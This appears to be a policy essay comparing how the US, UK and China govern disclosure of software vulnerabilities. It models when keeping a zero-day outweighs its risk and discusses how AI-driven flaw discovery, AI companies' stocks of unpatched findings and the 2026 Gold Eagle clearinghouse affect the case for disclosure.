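The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process began in 2010 as an internal mechanism at the National Security Agency, according to Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch*. Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* reports that President Obama made disclosure the default in January 2014, so an agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret had to argue its case. Outsiders knew few details until November 2017, when the White House published a charter for the process.

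Under the charter, a board of ten departments and agencies makes the decisions. Its members are the departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department and has a strong interest in keeping flaws, handles the board's paperwork as its secretariat.

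A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Under the charter, a flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, so the board does not consider n-days or flaws that a vendor is still fixing. The agency that has the flaw submits it with a recommendation, and the secretariat tells the other members within one business day. Any member with an interest in the flaw then has five business days to agree or object. If the board can't reach a consensus, it takes a majority vote, and a member that loses can appeal to more senior officials. If the board decides to disclose, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

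The charter's criteria fall into four groups. For defense, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the vendor would fix it and users would install the fix. Against this, the board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, police and military work, and whether the agency could get the same result another way. The other two groups cover relations with industry and with foreign governments. The charter doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so two boards could apply them to the same flaw and disagree.

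The exceptions could be large. An agreement with a foreign government or a company, such as a nondisclosure agreement with an exploit seller, may prevent the government from disclosing a flaw. Another exception covers sensitive operations, and the details of both exceptions are in a classified annex. In 2016, the FBI said it could not submit the method that had opened the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone for review, because it had bought only the use of the method and not the technical details.

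Published counts are scarce. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not give a total or say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them. Congress later required annual reports, and the first public figures showed 39 disclosures in 2023. The board had already considered ten of those flaws in earlier years, which suggests that reviewing kept flaws again sometimes changes the outcome. The figures don't include the number of flaws kept, so outsiders can't calculate the share the government discloses.

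The NSA also kept secret some flaws in products that American companies relied on, even though the government's default was to disclose them. After the Shadow Brokers leak, Healey concluded that under the government's stated policy the agency "almost certainly should have disclosed" the flaws it knew of in Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet network equipment.

### Britain and China

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its own process in November 2018. Its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), acknowledged at the time that the agency does not disclose every flaw it finds. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), an independent watchdog, oversees the process. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, GCHQ always starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. IPCO's *The Equities Process*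 states that the agency may keep a flaw only for a "clear and overriding" national security benefit.

A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first. Cases can then go to a board that includes other departments, and finally to the head of the NCSC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. If GCHQ keeps a flaw secret, it reviews that decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. SecurityWeek reports that the NCSC also promises to send any flaw reported by outsiders to the vendor without putting it through this process, so researchers can report flaws without adding to those GCHQ keeps.

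Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, called it naive to think that the government should disclose every flaw. He argued that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but defenders would see fewer of them and have less say in whether to disclose them. This is a good reason to include defenders in the decision, but it does not show that GCHQ was right to keep any particular flaw.

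Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that provide network products there to report any flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rule encourages independent researchers to report to the ministry but does not require it. If a researcher tells the vendor, however, the vendor must report the flaw. The rule also forbids people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had found Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging library, and the company had told the library's maintainers but had not told the ministry promptly enough.

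If a vendor takes 100 days to release a fix, the ministry knows about the flaw for at least 98 of them. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Cary and Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one with ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This is evidence that Chinese spies can get early access to the reports. It is not publicly known how often they have used a reported flaw in an attack.

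| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | New flaws that government agencies hold | Flaws known to GCHQ | Flaws that vendors learn of in their products |
| Starting position | Disclose to the vendor | Disclose to the vendor | Report to the state |
| Who can decide to keep a flaw | A board of ten departments and agencies | GCHQ's panels, then the head of the NCSC | No published procedure |
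| Review of kept flaws | Every year | Within twelve months | No published procedure |
| Outside check | Reports to Congress | IPCO, by law since December 2022 | None published |

### When keeping a flaw is worth the risk

The criteria in the American charter amount to a comparison between what the government gains from a secret flaw and what the country may lose if somebody else finds it. In a simple form, the government should keep a flaw only while

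v > q × h × D

Here v is the yearly value of the access the flaw provides, beyond what the agency could get by other means. The hazard h is the yearly rate at which others find the flaw, q is the share of those finders who would exploit it rather than report it, and D is the damage an attack would do to the country before a fix arrived. Theft of the government's own tools can be included as another way an attacker could learn of the flaw.

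Suppose a flaw is worth $10 million a year to an agency, half of the people who might find it would use it in attacks, and those attacks would do $100 million of damage. The table applies the rediscovery rates discussed earlier.

| Annual rediscovery rate | Hazard per year | Expected harm per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Busby's collection) | 0.059 | $2.95 million | Keep |
| 12.7% (Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL) | 0.136 | $6.8 million | Keep |
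| 18% | 0.2 | $10 million | Either |
| 44% (ten times as much searching as for Busby) | 0.59 | $29.5 million | Disclose |

Disclosing a flaw becomes the better choice when the chance that someone else will find it exceeds about 18 per cent a year. Both of the older measurements are below that threshold, and the rate that would follow from ten times as much searching is well above it. But the threshold depends heavily on the estimates of the flaw's intelligence value and the damage an attack would do. If an attack would do $200 million of damage, the threshold drops to 9.5 per cent. Nobody can measure the value or the damage well, and the agency that wants to keep the flaw usually knows the most about its intelligence value.

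Caulfield, Ioannidis and Pym argued in *The U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (2017) that the government is choosing when to disclose a flaw, not whether to. They modelled how to combine the known criteria to find the best date, and applied the model to the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited after the leak from the NSA. With the fixed numbers in the table, the best date is either today or never, but timing matters if the numbers change. For example, if the flaw's value halves each year because the targets are replacing their phones, and the rediscovery rate is 12.7 per cent, the expected harm exceeds the value after about seven months, five months before an annual review would find this.

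### Does AI favour disclosure?

The argument that AI discovery strengthens the case for disclosure has three premises. More searching should make an adversary more likely to find a flaw that a government is keeping secret. Secret flaws should also last less time, so a government gains less by keeping one. And an agency that discloses a flaw should be able to find another more cheaply.

The first premise is well supported for flaws that public models can find, such as the one in PHP. It affects the inequality most directly, because a tenfold increase in the hazard raises the expected harm tenfold.

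A shorter expected lifetime is a weak reason to disclose a flaw that an agency can already exploit. Cryptographer Matthew Green points out that technology companies can use AI to search their own code continuously and fix what they find, which could shrink the supply of exploits governments rely on (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). If a vendor finds the agency's flaw, the agency loses its access but nobody gets attacked. Vendors' searches cut short both the benefit and the danger of keeping the flaw, so they do not by themselves change which is larger. A shorter lifetime does matter if the agency has not yet built an exploit. If the exploit would cost $3 million and the flaw is likely to last three months, access worth $10 million a year would bring in only about $2.5 million of value, and the agency does better to report the flaw at once.

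Cheaper replacements could matter as much as rediscovery. Suppose the agency can replace the flaw in the table for $2 million and loses access for a month while doing so. Giving up the flaw then costs about $2.8 million once, instead of $10 million a year. Even at the lowest rediscovery rate, keeping the flaw causes an expected $2.95 million of harm a year, so within a year disclosure prevents more harm than it costs. The replacement flaw is dangerous too, but it was in the software before the agency found it, so disclosing the old flaw still leaves users with one fewer.

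### The objections

Governments most want exploit chains for phones, and the evidence that rediscovery is rising is weakest for the rare flaws in those chains. If the rediscovery hazard for such a flaw is still 0.059 and a skilled team would need months to replace it, the agency in the example should keep it. This objection limits the argument for disclosure but doesn't defeat it, because the board decides about each flaw separately. An agency could keep the rare link in a chain and disclose one that public models can find, though it would then have to replace the disclosed link.

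Disclosure protects people only if somebody fixes the flaw. E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* reports that Michael Duffy, the acting US federal chief information security officer, told the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that the backlog of flaws awaiting repair was larger than ever. If a report has a 25 per cent chance of producing a fix, disclosure prevents a quarter of the expected harm. At the highest rate in the table, that is $7.4 million a year, which is less than the $10 million of intelligence value, so the decision changes back to keeping the flaw.

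A government can help speed up repairs by sending a tested patch with the report and paying the maintainers to review it, which would be a small expense next to the sums in the example. An agency that cites slow repairs as a reason for secrecy should first have to show that it could not speed them up.

Another objection is that a country may give up the flaws it knows about while its rivals keep theirs. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, a 2010 position paper by Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, uses two game-theoretic models to study nations that must choose between sharing flaws to protect themselves and keeping them for attack. An invented game shows what the choice depends on. Two countries run the same software, and each secretly knows of one flaw in it. A country gains 5 by using its flaw and loses 8 if the other country uses a flaw against it.

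| | Rival discloses | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| We disclose | 0 for us, 0 for the rival | −8 for us, 5 for the rival |
| We keep | 5 for us, −8 for the rival | −3 for us, −3 for the rival |

If the countries hold different flaws, each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of −3. But if they hold the same flaw, disclosure by one disarms both. When a rival keeps its flaws, a country does better to disclose if the chance that they hold the same flaw is above 62.5 per cent. A country therefore does not always need its rival to promise to disclose too, and it needs that promise less as overlap grows. Few pairs of stockpiles are likely to overlap that much, but a country may also value the protection disclosure gives it against criminals, which the game leaves out.

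Agreements between governments would help with flaws that don't overlap. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argued for an international framework when European countries had barely begun to discuss their own equities processes. Such a framework would be hard to enforce because no country can inspect another's secret stock.

Finally, AI makes it cheap to build a large stockpile as well as to replace a lost flaw. If an agency can find flaws for a few thousand dollars each, it can hold hundreds for less than it used to pay for one good exploit. As rediscovery becomes more common, the agency also has a reason to keep spares. To have a 99 per cent chance that at least one way into a system will still be secret after a year, it needs two independent flaws if 5.7 per cent of flaws are lost each year, and six if 44 per cent are.

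The best argument that AI will not lead governments to disclose more is that an agency's incentive to hoard flaws grows even as each hoarded flaw becomes more dangerous. Weighing each flaw's value to the agency against its expected harm would still limit the stock, because each extra way into the same system adds little value, while the expected harm from each flaw is about the same. The sixth spare may be worth $100,000 a year to an agency while exposing the country to $29.5 million of expected harm. A theft could also expose the whole stock at once. But this limit holds only if someone makes the agency count the harm to other people, and the departments on the board have less time to argue over each flaw when there are hundreds.

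### Flaws held by AI companies

By November 2026, Anthropic alone had about 8,600 reported or confirmed findings with no known patch, although some were duplicates or mistakes. Each week the company was sending open-source projects nearly four times as many reports as the number of flaws the US government disclosed in all of 2023. The flaws in the two counts may differ greatly in severity, but the comparison suggests how far the search for flaws has moved outside government.

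The US process covers only flaws that the government holds. Anthropic and OpenAI follow disclosure policies that they wrote and can change, as Anthropic did in November. No outside board decides how long a laboratory may keep a flaw secret, who on its staff may see it or which partner learns of it first. Unlike spy agencies, the companies have no known programme for using flaws against targets, and most of their delay in disclosure comes from limits on checking and repair. The danger is that somebody will steal the findings or an employee will misuse them.

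Partners hold unpatched flaws too. A ProPublica investigation, republished by Techdirt, describes a slide from a Microsoft meeting in May 2026. According to the slide, Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. A manager said at the meeting that engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. Microsoft has every right to know about flaws in its own products, but until it fixes these, anyone who stole the list would have more than 200 serious ways to attack companies and governments.

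Sharing a flaw before disclosure further increases the number of people who know about it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the company led a coalition that worked on the PHP flaws for two months. Partners such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the public knew of the flaws. Zorz reports that under OpenAI's plan for later cases, the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Maintainers know the software, but they may not know which hospitals or power companies depend on it, or which partners can keep a secret.

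China's rule makes no exception for flaws that AI finds. A vendor that uses a model to search the products it sells there must therefore report each flaw to the ministry within two days, and one successful search could require hundreds of reports. It is unclear how far foreign vendors comply.

### What governments could see in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives the US government two possible routes to AI-found flaws. One is early access to the models. The director of the NSA decides which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with it to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out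 using the arrangement to create a licensing requirement.

The other route is a clearinghouse for the flaws themselves. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July and said it had already begun to take in and rank flaws. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) run it with companies. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a September briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, Gold Eagle checks AI-generated reports, removes duplicates and then discloses the flaws through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University. Companies choose whether to take part.

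Officials may also be using the models directly for defense. CPO Magazine mentions reports that the NSA and CISA have used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks, even though Anthropic was on a federal blacklist.

The executive order brings the NSA into both the early-access scheme and the clearinghouse, but does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or say whether the agency may use early access to find flaws for espionage. Under the 2017 charter, a new flaw that the NSA found with a company's model should go to the board like any other. It is less clear what happens to a flaw that a laboratory sends to Gold Eagle before telling the vendor. The clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed, but the Department of War, which helps run it, includes the agencies that use flaws in operations.

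No public evidence shows that the NSA has kept a Gold Eagle report for its own use, or that a laboratory has given an intelligence agency flaws to exploit. Either is possible, and because the work is secret, the lack of evidence offers little reassurance. The government has not announced any change to the 2017 charter, although it may have made one in secret.

Companies can decline to send reports, so doubts about what happens to those reports could do harm even if unfounded. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share findings. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had not published rules on confidentiality or on how it would rank the flaws. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*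 (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

### Proposals for reform

Many proposals predate AI discovery. Schwartz and Knake, who had served as cybersecurity directors at the White House National Security Council, argued in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016) that the government could publish how many flaws it discloses and how long it keeps them without revealing how it found them. According to Schneier's *Report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (2016), they also wanted an executive order to bind every agency and a public statement of the general criteria for deciding whether to disclose flaws. CyberScoop adds that they proposed moving the process from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security and banning purchases of zero-days under nondisclosure agreements.

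| Proposal of 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Executive order binding all agencies | The 2017 charter is a policy document, which a president can change without telling the public |
| Public criteria | Published in 2017 |
| Total figures and time kept | A public count of disclosures for 2023, but no count of kept flaws |
| Management outside the NSA | The NSA remained the secretariat |
| Ban on secret purchase terms | The charter allows such terms as an exception |

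Hennessey (2016), in *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy*, welcomed some of these recommendations but called a few counterproductive. Under the purchase ban, sellers who expect the government to disclose an exploit will charge more or refuse to sell, because they can't sell it to anyone else. If AI lets agencies find more flaws themselves, they will depend less on such sellers, and a ban will hinder them less than it would have in 2016.

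AI discovery has revived the debate. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (September 2026) argued that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will find so many more of them. Daniel helped run the government's process for deciding whether to disclose or keep flaws when he was White House cybersecurity coordinator under Obama. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, wants disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort with sustained investment in automated repair, according to the abstract in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026).

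The inequality suggests that an annual review is too slow if a new model can raise the rediscovery rate overnight. In the worked example, a jump from the lowest rate to the highest turns a kept flaw from a net gain of about $7 million a year into a net loss of $19.5 million a year, and the loss could continue until the next review. The board could reconsider the flaws it has kept whenever a much better model becomes public. Agencies could also run current public models on the software that contains their secret flaws, which would give the board its first direct estimate of the rediscovery risk. Failing to find a flaw this way would not prove it safe to keep.

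For Gold Eagle, the US government could copy the NCSC's promise that flaws outsiders report go to the vendor and never enter the equities process. The agencies would lose little by promising this, since a company that distrusts the clearinghouse will not send them the flaws anyway. The promise would be more convincing if an independent inspector could check the records, as IPCO does in Britain.

An equities process would suit AI companies badly, because they have no legitimate espionage to weigh against disclosure. They need rules for storing flaws safely, including limits on who can see them, prompt notice to maintainers after a theft and a public count of unreported findings. Anthropic already publishes counts and hashes voluntarily. A law could require the same of every AI company with a large stock of flaws, and could require each company to tell at least an independent overseer about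 any access it gives intelligence agencies. Neither the public nor the equities board can see these transfers today.
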